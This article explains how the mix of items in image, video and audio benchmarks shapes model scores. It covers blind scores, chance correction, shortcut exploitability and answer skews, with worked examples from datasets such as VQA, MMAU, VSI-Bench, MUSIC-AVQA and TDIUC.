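# How the Composition of Test Sets Biases the Evaluation of Vision-Language and Audio-Language Models

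## How the make-up of a test set enters the score

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An audio-language model does the same with speech, music or other sound, and an omni-modal model accepts images or video, sound and text together. Each kind of input is called a modality. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and the usual score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. An item is one question with its image, sound or video, any answer options, and its recorded correct answer. Choosing different items can change the score a lot, even if the model stays the same.

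Test items differ in how much they depend on the image or recording. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) pairs a photograph with the question "How many slices of pizza are there?" A model without the photograph can only guess a plausible number. In *MMAU* (2024), a benchmark of 10,000 multiple-choice questions on sound, music and speech, one task is to "identify the source of the moo sound" in a recording. As Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, the word "moo" already implies a cow, so a language model can pick the right option without the recording.

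### The score as a weighted average

Sort the items of a benchmark into types, such as counting, reading text and naming colours. Let wₜ be the share of items that belong to type t, and aₜ the model's accuracy on that type. The overall score is then

S = Σ wₜ aₜ

where the shares add up to one. The accuracies depend on the model. The weights depend on whoever built the test.

Suppose model A answers 90% of one type of item correctly and 40% of another, while model B answers 70% of both correctly. B scores 70 on any mix of the two. If the first type makes up 80% of the test, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 and beats B. If the two types are evenly mixed, A scores 65 and loses. The models tie when the first type makes up 60% of the test, and A leads above that share. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only if each model is better on one of the types.

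The weighting of a test set can change which of two real models ranks first. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 7,262 items from 18 widely used image benchmarks, sorted into seven skill groups. When every group counts equally, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite leads GPT-5 by 52.7 to 51.4. When every item counts equally, GPT-5 leads by 52.9 to 51.5 on the same answers. Flash Lite's lead depends on a single group, diagrams and text reading, where it is 14.8 points ahead. GPT-5 leads by about a point when the other six groups are averaged equally. Across all 27 models the two averages give nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical), so the weighting mostly matters between models with close scores.

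New test sets are still often unbalanced. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions in seven categories. Two categories, text reading (OCR) and what Su and colleagues call structured visual perception, hold 70.9% of the items, and the largest category is 11 times the size of the smallest. Su and colleagues kept the imbalance because correcting it would have meant discarding valid questions, and they report each category separately. GPT-6 Astra comes first overall with 65.6%, ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. But Qwen-3.8-Max scores higher on OCR (62.7% to 58.0%), while Astra scores higher on structured perception (82.5% to 73.1%). On a test made only of those two categories, Astra would lead as long as OCR made up less than two-thirds of the items.

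Such disagreements between types can be common among text-only language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs rank in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports. Pairs with nearly equal overall scores, a median of 1.24 points apart, still differed by a median of 4.70 points in their results by subject.

The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards that average whole benchmarks. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of vision-language models, averages eight benchmark scores by default, so an item in a small benchmark counts for more than an item in a large one. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found one timetable question, with the same image and the same four choices, in both MathVista and MMStar. Because both benchmarks are among the eight, that question counts twice in the average.

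### Skewed answers, shortcuts and thin coverage

A test set's answers can be as unbalanced as its question types. If 60 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2", a model that always replies "2" scores 60% on them without counting anything. If counting questions also make up most of the benchmark, that 60% largely determines the overall score.

Other items contain a shortcut, meaning any pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the input or skill the item is meant to test. For example, a model can answer "Which instrument plays the solo?" without the recording if violin is the only instrument among the options. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates shortcuts by where they come from. Some rely on knowledge from a language model's initial training on text, which lets it answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the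 usual dimensions of refrigerators. Others are statistical and come from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers, like the surplus of "2"s. Benchmark builders can correct such a surplus by balancing the answers, but they cannot remove knowledge the model already has.

A test may also cover its modalities unevenly. If 90 of 100 questions about videos can be answered with the sound off, a model that ignores the soundtrack can score 90%, and perfect use of the soundtrack adds at most ten points. MMAU-Pro, an audio benchmark of 5,305 items, is an example. Foo and colleagues ran eight models with and without the recordings and found that removing them lowered scores most, by 36.9 points, on items that test instruction following. Only 87 items, 1.6% of the benchmark, test this skill, so a model that improved on them by 30 points would raise its overall score by about half a point.

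A test item can include both a picture and a question without testing the two together. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes answers that depend on one modality alone from answers that depend on the combination. It gives sarcasm as an example of the second kind, since sarcasm is apparent only when the literal words conflict with the voice or the face.

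The composition of a test set can hide competence as well as inflate it. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, noted that a model good at spatial reasoning gets little credit when colour questions are far more common, and proposed averaging scores over question types instead. Faulty items lower scores more directly. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. When the DatologyAI Team (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, cleaned up a pool of 33 image datasets, scores on counting questions went up, which the team attributes to removing wrong labels that had penalised correct answers. In an original pool of 23,250 items, Yuan and colleagues found 695 that none of 12 models ever answered correctly, and manual checks showed that 27.8% of those were defective. Very easy items also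 hide differences between models. If every model solves half the test, a ten-point difference on the other half becomes a five-point difference in the overall score. In Yuan and colleagues' pool, the 12 models averaged above 90% on nearly half the items.

### Blind score, input gain and chance

Researchers run the same model twice to measure how much of its score depends on the picture or sound. The full score is the model's accuracy when it receives every input the item contains. The blind score is its accuracy when it receives only the text, whether the missing input is a picture or sound. The input gain is the full score minus the blind score. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced this measure as "multi-modal gain".

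Input gain is a weighted average over question types. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, adding the image to a question-only model raised its accuracy by 2.1 points on both yes/no and number questions, and by 13.1 points on all others. A test with more yes/no questions would have shown a smaller gain for the same two models. The gain is also a limited measure of visual ability. *The Expense of Seeing* (2026) argues that if a model fails after a tester removes information it needs, this does not prove that the model cannot process images.

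A blind score needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Chance is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and close to zero when the model has to produce a free answer from a large range of possibilities. Dividing the blind score by the full score is misleading because it ignores chance. If a model scores 25% blind and 50% with the image on four-option items, the ratio is one half, so half the score seems to come from the text. But random guessing alone gives 25%, so the blind score is no evidence that the text helped the model answer.

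The correction follows from a simple picture of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction q of the items and picks evenly among the options on the rest. With chance level c, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)c, which gives q = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Divide the blind q by the full q, and the factor 1 − c cancels:

chance-corrected blind share = (blind score − c) / (full score − c)

In the example this is 0/25, or zero.

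Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, computed both figures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. On multiple-choice items they obtained the following, with scores and chance levels in per cent:

| Benchmark | Full score | Blind score | Chance | Blind ÷ full | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
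| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it. But without the image, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two-thirds on MathVerse. Correcting for chance also lowers the ratio for audio. Foo and colleagues report the raw ratio, which is 0.65 for their MMAU averages of 44.6% without the recording and 68.6% with it. Subtracting 25% for chance from both averages lowers the ratio to 0.45.

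The corrected share can be very uncertain. For MMVP, which has 300 items, its 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.34. When the full score barely exceeds chance, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Ye and colleagues got −2.44 for the model InternVL3-9B on a set where it scored 29.4% against a chance level of 26.8%. The choice of c can also change the sign of the corrected share. For HallusionBench, which consists of yes/no questions answered in free text, the share is 0.79 if c is zero and −0.26 if c is one half.

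Chance also grows with the number of attempts. The probability that at least one of m independent random guesses among k options is right is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

On a four-option question, the chance that at least one random guess is right is 44% for two independent guesses, 58% for three and 76% for five. This matters both when a benchmark credits a model for one correct answer in several tries and when a builder discards every item that at least one of several blind models gets right. Five models guessing independently would remove about three-quarters of a four-option test. Models that favour the same options would get more of the same items right, and so remove fewer. Su and colleagues count an item as solved if any of three tries is right, but they ask for short free answers, where a random guess is rarely right, except probably when the answer is a small count.

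### From question-only baselines to multiple-choice suites

Testing models without the image goes back to the original VQA dataset. In 2015 Agrawal and colleagues reported that always answering "yes" scored 29.66% on open-ended questions, a neural network that read only the question scored 50.39%, and their best model with the image scored 57.75%. People scored 40.81% when they saw only the question and 83.30% when they also saw the image. The question-only network probably beat people without the image by about ten points because it had learned from the training questions which answers were common, though scoring by exact wording will also have lowered people's scores. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found the same pattern on the smaller DAQUAR dataset, where a language-only model scored 17.15% and people without the image scored 7.86%. Dataset builders responded with VQA v2, which gave each question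 two images with different answers, and then with VQA-CP, which changed the answer distribution between training and test. Madaan and colleagues describe what followed as a cat-and-mouse game that continues with MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and its revision MMMU-Pro. Audio researchers adopted the check too. When *MMAU* replaced its recordings with random noise, some models' scores hardly changed. By then multiple choice had become a common format, used for all of MMStar and most of MMMU. It raises the chance level from almost nothing to about a quarter, and it gives a model without the image the answer options as well as the question. The options had already helped the question-only network in 2015, when its score rose from 50.39% to 55.88% once it had 18 answers to choose from.

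## What success with missing input can and cannot prove

A partial-input probe gives a model only part of a test item, such as the question without its photograph. The blind score comes from such a probe. A high blind score does not prove that a model ignores images, nor does a low one prove that the test requires them.

### Answers that need both inputs

Suppose every photograph in a test shows a door that is either open or closed, and every question is either "Is the door open?" or "Is the door closed?" The photograph and the question each carry one bit of information. For the photograph, 0 means the door is closed and 1 means it is open. For the question, 0 means "Is the door open?" and 1 means "Is the door closed?" The answer is "yes" only when the two bits differ.

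| Door | Question | Answer | Share of balanced set | Share of skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed (0) | open? (0) | no | 25% | 40% |
| closed (0) | closed? (1) | yes | 25% | 40% |
| open (1) | open? (0) | yes | 25% | 10% |
| open (1) | closed? (1) | no | 25% | 10% |

In the balanced set, a model given only the question or only the photograph scores 50%, while a model given both can score 100%. The skewed set follows the same rule, but 80% of its doors are closed, so a model given only the question can assume every door is closed and score 80%. A model given only the photograph still scores 50%. The images the builder collected therefore partly determine how much a question depends on its image.

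The balanced set has only combined dependence, because neither input predicts the answer without the other. In the skewed set, the text also predicts the answer by itself, which is single-modality dependence. Real benchmarks can come close to the balanced case. Madaan and colleagues note that POPE and MME ask questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no" about the same images, so the image alone does not favour either answer. However, only four of the 23 benchmarks in their study showed combined dependence alone.

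A dataset builder cannot remove every pattern by balancing the data. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with the same two-bit rule. Neither bit alone helps predict the answer, so the only pattern left is in the pair. Balancing the pairs as well would mean that, for the question "Is the door open?", half the open doors were labeled "yes" and half "no", which would leave nothing to learn.

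### A model of where the answer comes from

Madaan and colleagues put both kinds of dependence into one formula. With y for the answer, x₁ for the image and x₂ for the text, it reads

p(y, x₁, x₂, v = 1) = p(y) p(x₁ | y) p(x₂ | y) p(v = 1 | x₁, x₂, y)

The first three factors describe an answer, an image that suits it, and a text that suits it, with image and text drawn independently given the answer. The last factor contains the selection variable v and depends on all three together. It is large for combinations that fit and small for those that do not. *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning* (Madaan, Makino and colleagues, 2024) explains that v, which equals 1 for every item, ties image and text together once the answer is fixed and does not represent the choice of which examples enter a dataset.

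In the balanced door set, both answers are equally common, and for each answer, so are both kinds of photograph and both questions. The last factor is 1 when door, question and answer agree and 0 otherwise, so it accounts for all the dependence. The 2024 paper gives tiger detection as an example of the opposite case, where the last factor is constant. A tiger's shape and texture each point to "tiger" separately, and a system can simply add up the two clues.

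From the formula it follows that the probability of an answer, given both inputs, is proportional to

p(y) × (image term) × (text term) × (joint term)

Madaan, Makino and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on each modality and another on both together, then combined them. Joint information was more useful on NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two images. Single-modality information was more useful for diagnosis from knee scans, and both kinds helped on visual question answering.

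A blind score does not measure the text term of this formula, because the formula can produce the skewed door set from a flat text term, one that favours neither answer. Suppose that, under either answer, 80% of the doors are closed and both questions are equally common, and that the last factor keeps only the combinations in which door, question and answer agree. This gives the skewed set, where "open?" goes with 80% of the "no" answers and "closed?" with 80% of the "yes" answers. A text-only model therefore scores 80% because of a skew in images it never receives.

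### Exploitability and the residual

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, define how far a test gives way to shortcuts. An attacker is any model or rule that answers without the skill under test, for example by reading only the options. For a benchmark B with chance level c and a set A of attackers, the exploitability is

ε = max over a in A of accuracy(a) − c

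A model with full score s then has the residual

residual = s − c − ε

Chance cancels out of the residual, which is just the model's score minus the best attacker's score.

On ExAct, a benchmark of expert commentary on physical skills, Claude Opus 5 acted as the attacker and picked the correct option on 240 of 300 sampled items (80%) when given the options but not the question or the video. In one item about a basketball shot, the correct option was the only one that said "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gave no reason for its advice. That item has five options. If all 300 items do, chance is 20% and the exploitability is 60 points. If a video model scored 84% on the same items, its residual would be 84 − 20 − 60 = 4 points.

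Now suppose another attacker reads the question as well as the options and scores 86%. Exploitability rises to 66 points and the residual falls to −2, although the video model and its answers have not changed. Adding attackers can raise the highest attacker score but never lower it, so Song and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on exploitability and say that a positive residual "rules out only the shortcuts tested". They also regard a benchmark as broken once an attacker comes within five points of a reference model's full score, about the sampling margin for 300 items. By that standard, the original residual of 4 points would be weak evidence that the model uses the video.

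A positive residual doesn't rule out a combination of the tested shortcuts, because the formula accounts only for the best single attacker. If one attacker solves 60% of the items and a weaker one solves 15% that the first misses, a model that exploited both patterns could in principle reach 75% without using the video. Its residual would be 15 points.

The residual also doesn't show which items the model solved. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that look for the error in an AI agent's run, points out that a difference between two accuracies equals gains minus losses. The 4 points in the ExAct example could mean that the video model solved everything the attacker solved plus another 4% of the items, or that it solved all of the 20% the attacker missed but failed on 16% that the attacker got right. Those two models would differ greatly in what they can do with a video,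 so the item-by-item overlap is worth reporting beside the residual.

### Why a low blind score does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets that pass partial-input probes but are still trivial to solve. They worked with SNLI, a text dataset that pairs premises with hypotheses. A model must classify each pair by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The usual probe is to train a new model on the hypotheses alone.

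Their clearest construction places one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The pair fixes the label:

| Premise word | with B | with D | with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the code words are the only clue, a model given one half of the item scores 33% and a model given both halves scores 100%. This 67-point difference is the largest possible, yet the task requires no understanding of language. This is combined dependence, as in the door example, but on a meaningless code. An image benchmark would have the same flaw if, for example, a watermark in the photograph and the wording of the question together gave away the answer, and a large input gain would not reveal it.

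Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with full items and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the second score to 74.6%, which means the model solved 15% of the items it had failed before. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model now answers "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues class this as an artifact, since the noun looks useless to a person. It could also be a weak but real regularity, since people do smile for cameras. Either way, the hypothesis-only probe had missed a pattern that a full-input model could use.

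Text-only probes of vision benchmarks also cannot find patterns that involve the missing image, a limit Brown and colleagues accept for their own audit. A model can also get a low blind score because it declines to guess, even on a test full of guessable items. When Brown and colleagues ran GPT-4o without images, they counted replies with no recognisable option as wrong, and most of those replies were refusals.

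### Why a high blind score does not show that the model ignores the image

A text-only model answers "What colour is the banana?" with "yellow", and a model that also receives the photograph gives the same answer. The matching answers don't show whether the second model used the photograph. A photograph of a green banana could show this, because the correct answer would no longer match the text-only model's answer.

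Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this kind of check on text in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, the language model RoBERTa scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on full items. On a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the scores were 65% and 82%. They picked items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, the ones most likely to contain shortcuts. They then rewrote the context to change the correct label and left the rest of each item alone. For example, for the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara and put her on the ox's back, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

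A model that ignored the context would keep its old answers and fail most of the 600 rewritten items. The full-input RoBERTa model got about three-quarters of them right, but only 42% of those changed from neutral to entailment. So the model did use the context, though unevenly. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score means the full model might be ignoring something important, and that only a further test can show whether it is. They compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but may learn the task properly when shown the whole example.

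Their study covered one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. It replaced one half of an item with the same half of a random other item and counted how often the model changed its answer. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points higher than always giving the most common answer, yet full-input models changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap. On MNLI, another inference dataset, the partial-input advantage was smaller, between 20 and 30 points, and full-input models changed only 47% to 82% of their answers. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how often full-input models changed their answers.

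Two of the ten datasets, NLVR2 and VQA v2, contain images. On NLVR2, the vision-language model BLIP changed 96% of its answers whether Elazar and colleagues swapped the image or the text. On VQA v2, it changed 89.6% when they swapped the question and 65.1% when they swapped the image. An unchanged answer can still be correct for the new image. This happened in 4 of 25 image swaps that they checked by hand, mostly when the answer was "no". On that small sample, a perfect model would have changed only about 84% of its answers. The gap between 65.1% and 84% suggests that BLIP relied on the question alone for some items.

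Older studies trained a separate model to get a blind score, but researchers now usually run the same model without the image. This shows what that model can do with text, but not what it does when the image is present. Elazar and colleagues add that a model trained on complete items may behave oddly when half of an item is missing. For the same reason, Madaan and colleagues swap inputs instead of blanking them. A clearly positive input gain is stronger evidence because it means the image improved some answers, although perhaps through a shortcut in the image. A gain of zero is harder to interpret, since the image may help on some items and hurt on as many others.

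### Is it a fault to answer from knowledge?

A text prior is the answer a model expects based only on the question's wording and general knowledge. People have them too, so someone asked "How tall is the refrigerator?" can give a decent estimate without seeing it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that such expectations are part of understanding language. Speakers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill in the most likely context. A person who hears "Who is the president of the U.S.?" assumes the question means the current president, but would answer differently if the conversation were about a television series. Models also need defaults, such as assuming that elephants are taller than zebras, even though a story may contain a tiny elephant. If dataset builders remove these regularities by balancing the data, models cannot learn them. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather supply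 richer context and let a model abstain or ask when the context is insufficient.

Success from partial input can also involve real skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from text questions. All the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Sometimes the models picked an option for a shallow reason, such as a number that looked "messy", but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones.

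A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study of the same behaviour, found that reconstructing the question explained only part of the success. Still, a model that rules out false statements about spiders and rabbits is showing some of the knowledge and reasoning that a science test is meant to measure.

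That defence does not extend to a test of vision. Brown and colleagues call any pattern that replaces the image a shortcut "regardless of origin", even if it reflects a true fact about the world. Their project page gives the question "Which item is closest to the bed?", where the answer is "lamp" far more often than chance. Lamps do stand next to beds in real bedrooms, but a model that relies on this pattern has not located anything in the picture, so a score built on such answers is little evidence of spatial reasoning. Song and colleagues also judge a test against its stated purpose. They note that a benchmark of knowledge could be exempt from having to resist text-only attackers, although they run those attackers on every benchmark.

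The origin of a shortcut matters for repairing it, because rebalancing the answers can remove a statistical shortcut but not a knowledge-based one. Brown and colleagues tell the two kinds apart by training a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. The model learned a good deal from VSI-Bench, a set of mostly templated questions about indoor videos. It learned almost nothing from MMMU, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Blind success on MMMU therefore seems to come mainly from knowledge. The lamp example falls between the two kinds, because the regularity is real but a benchmark can exaggerate it by including too many bedrooms where it holds.

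*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) corrects the model's answers instead of changing the test. It treats the text prior as the direct effect of the question on the answer and subtracts this from the total effect of question and image. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a banana in a photograph. In this invented example, "yellow" scores 5 from question and image together, 4 of it from the question alone, while "green" scores 4 in total, 1 of it from the question. Subtraction leaves 1 for "yellow" and 3 for "green", so the model answers "green". The method did well on VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and test. But if the photograph were too dark to show the colour, the same subtraction would discard "yellow", the best guess available, which is the loss that Schwartz and Stanovsky warn about.

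The two positions are less opposed than they look. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data, and a model can keep its knowledge of how big refrigerators usually are while a vision test asks about an unusually small one. The test builder still has to be careful with the mix of usual and unusual cases. If every refrigerator in the test is unusually small, a model can correctly answer "shorter than normal" without seeing the image. Likewise, replacing a surplus of closed doors with an equal surplus of open ones leaves the blind score at 80%.

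## Counts of questions, answers and subjects inside the test sets

Anyone with a benchmark's questions and answer key can check its mix of cases by counting, without running a model.

### Answers that come up too often

VSI-Bench contains 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and 565 of them ask how many of some object there are. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of these counting questions have the answer "2". A model that answered "2" to every counting question would therefore get at least 283 exactly right, about 5.5% of the benchmark, and would earn partial credit for near misses.

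CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, has a depth task in which the model picks the closer of two objects. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. This probably reflects how people take and label photographs, since a book has to be fairly near the camera before anyone can recognise it, while a bookcase is easy to see from across a room.

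Numerical answers can also cluster. The largest question type in VSI-Bench, with 953 items, asks for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a guess of 90 will usually be close. Radiators average 146.3 cm with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm, so knowing the average helps much less.

The most detailed count of this kind concerns MUSIC-AVQA, which has 45,867 questions about videos of musical performances, all generated from 33 templates. Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, called a template skewed if one answer made up more than 60% of a two-answer question or more than 50% of a question with more answers. By that rule 15 of the 33 templates were skewed. Some of them were:

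| Template | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sound from the instrument in the video? | yes | 90% |
| Is there a voiceover? | no | 79.6% |
| Are there [two named instruments'] sounds? | yes | 78.8% |
| Is there [an instrument] in the entire video? | yes | 78.4% |
| Which [instrument] makes the sound first/last? | simultaneously | 74% |
| Where is the performance? | indoor | 72.6% |
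| Are there [two named instruments] in the video? | yes | 62.7% |

Liu and colleagues put the share of "simultaneously" answers at "nearly 80%" in their introduction and at 74% in their count by template. The 74% figure fits their other numbers. When they built the rebalanced MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, they added 81.1% more questions to this template, all with answers other than "simultaneously", which would lower a 74% share to the 41% they report.

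The voiceover template shows that a skew can come partly from bad labels. Some annotators took "voiceover" to mean a human voice over the music, while others took it to mean any sound from off screen. Liu and colleagues chose the second meaning, rechecked 1,278 of these questions and changed 169 answers. The share of "no" answers fell from 79.6% to 68%, so the labelling accounted for more than a third of the excess over 50%.

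Cut-offs such as 60% are a matter of choice. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look, Listen, and Answer*, measured the balance of the same dataset with normalised entropy:

H̄ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i and N is the number of possible answers. The result is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when every question has the same answer. Ma and colleagues treated a group of questions as imbalanced if it scored below 0.9, which for yes/no questions happens when one answer exceeds about 68%. A template with 62.7% "yes" scores 0.95, so it would pass their test but fail the one Liu and colleagues used.

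### How the skews arise

Kafle and Kanan report that 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" in the photographic part of the original VQA dataset have the answer "yes", because annotators tend to ask about things they can see in the picture.

A template avoids that habit but applies the same sentence to every scene, so the answers depend on which scenes the builder collected. Musicians in a group usually start together, for example, and most of the performances in MUSIC-AVQA took place indoors. Varying the object doesn't help if the object predicts the answer, as it does with dishwashers. Templated questions are also very alike. Ma and colleagues found that the 33 templates of MUSIC-AVQA use a vocabulary of only 93 words, and that a test question often differs from a training question by a single word. A model can easily associate the few words that change with an answer.

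Builders can design templates to prevent this. For their own dataset, Kafle and Kanan generated equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions about whether an object is present. For the "no" questions, they preferred absent objects of the same general kind as something in the picture, such as a truck in a street scene with cars but no trucks.

Language models that write multiple-choice questions put the right answer in some positions more often than others. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o placed the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time in three sets of text questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found similar skews in ten language models and five vision-language models. For the visual part, each model wrote 480 questions about 30 images. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 models B, and Gemini models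 B and C, while nearly every model underused D. When Tang and colleagues removed the option letters from text questions, the models put the right answer first even more often. Asking for a balanced spread nearly eliminated the skew in Gemini-3-Pro's reading and image questions, but smaller models still had trouble producing one.

This skew is easy to repair, because a builder can shuffle the options after the model has written them. Most video benchmarks seem fairly well balanced in this respect. Song and colleagues tested a rule that picks an option using only the positions of the right answers in earlier items, and across 113 benchmarks its median advantage over chance was zero. There are exceptions, such as SmartHome-Bench, which has two options per item and on which the rule beat chance by 13.2 points.

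The exceptions can be compared by computing normalised entropy over answer positions instead of answers. If GPT-4o's 80% were split evenly between B and C, and the remaining 20% evenly between A and D, the entropy would be 0.86. Song and colleagues report lower values for several four-option video benchmarks, including VANE-Bench (0.80), GUI-World (0.79), HLV-1K (0.79) and VAU-Bench (0.66).

Song and colleagues found benchmarks whose declared number of answer options did not match their items. ST-Evidence is listed with five options, which implies a chance level of 20%, but most of its sampled items have two, and the actual chance level is 47.5%. A model scoring 50% would appear to be 30 points above chance when it is 2.5 points above. SciVideoBench is also listed with five options, but most of its items have ten, so its actual chance level is lower than the listing implies.

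### Question types and how to average them

A few question types can dominate a model's score on Kafle and Kanan's dataset, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC). The dataset has 1,654,167 questions in 12 types. Object presence ("Is there a cat in the image?") accounts for 657,134 of them, or 40%. Another 366,654, or 22%, are "absurd" questions about things that are not in the picture, whose right answer is always "Does not apply". The smallest type, about what objects can be used for, has 521 questions.

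To keep the large types from deciding the result, Kafle and Kanan compute the accuracy aₜ for each type and then average over the k types in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (1/k) Σ aₜ

harmonic mean = k / Σ (1/aₜ)

The arithmetic mean gives every type the same weight. The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest scores. A model that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another has an arithmetic mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%.

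Several systems of the time were trained on TDIUC. MLP is a plain neural network that takes image and question features as input. MCB combines the two sets of features more elaborately, MCB-A adds attention to particular parts of the image, and RAU works towards the answer in several steps.

| System | Plain accuracy | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 42.80 |
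| MCB | 79.20 | 65.75 | 58.03 |
| MCB-A | 81.86 | 67.90 | 60.47 |
| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 59.00 |

MLP beats MCB by 1.9 points on plain accuracy but loses clearly on either mean. The absurd questions explain the reversal. MLP scores 12.5 points higher on them, and since they make up 22% of the dataset, they add about 2.8 points to its overall score relative to MCB's, more than its lead. MCB does better on nine of the other eleven question types.

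The reversal between RAU and MCB-A is much weaker. RAU's lead in plain accuracy again comes from absurd questions, but it trails by less than a tenth of a point on the arithmetic mean. Equal weighting also gives very small types a lot of influence. Only about 160 of the 521 questions on the uses of objects are in the test portion, and RAU trails MCB-A on them by 3.5 points, or about six questions. Those six questions account for nearly two-thirds of RAU's deficit on the harmonic mean, and three more correct answers among them would have put RAU ahead on the arithmetic mean. A paper that reports an average over types should therefore also report the number of test items in each type.

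Averaging over types does not correct for skewed answers within a type, so Kafle and Kanan compute accuracy separately for each distinct answer and average the results. If 90% of the answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", a model that always answers "yes" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but scores 50% on this measure. MCB-A's accuracy on scene recognition falls from 93.06% to 38.53% when computed this way. Five answers cover more than 80% of the scene questions, and the model is evidently poor at the rest. The measure has the same weakness as the other averages, since an answer that occurs a few times counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times.

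Reweighting matters less in a more recent benchmark, *OVEarth-Bench* (2026). It tests whether models can find what a text query describes in images of the Earth's surface, and scores how well the predicted region overlaps the true one. Several queries can refer to the same region, and some categories contain only one or two regions, so regions and categories with more queries count for more in the plain average. When every category was weighted equally, the top ten models stayed the same on two of the three tasks, and nine of the ten stayed the same on the third. Yuan and colleagues' comparison on image benchmarks, described earlier, gave a similar result. Reweighting matters more in TDIUC because two question types hold 62% of its questions and the systems differ sharply on one of them.

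### Speech, sound, music and languages

Audio benchmarks contain different amounts of each kind of audio. Foo and colleagues list the following item counts for three of these benchmarks. A dash means they give no separate figure.

| Benchmark | Speech | Sound | Music | All other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (test-mini) | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0 | 1,000 |
| MMAR | 294 | – | – | 706 | 1,000 |
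| MMAU-Pro | 891 | 1,047 | – | 3,367 | 5,305 |

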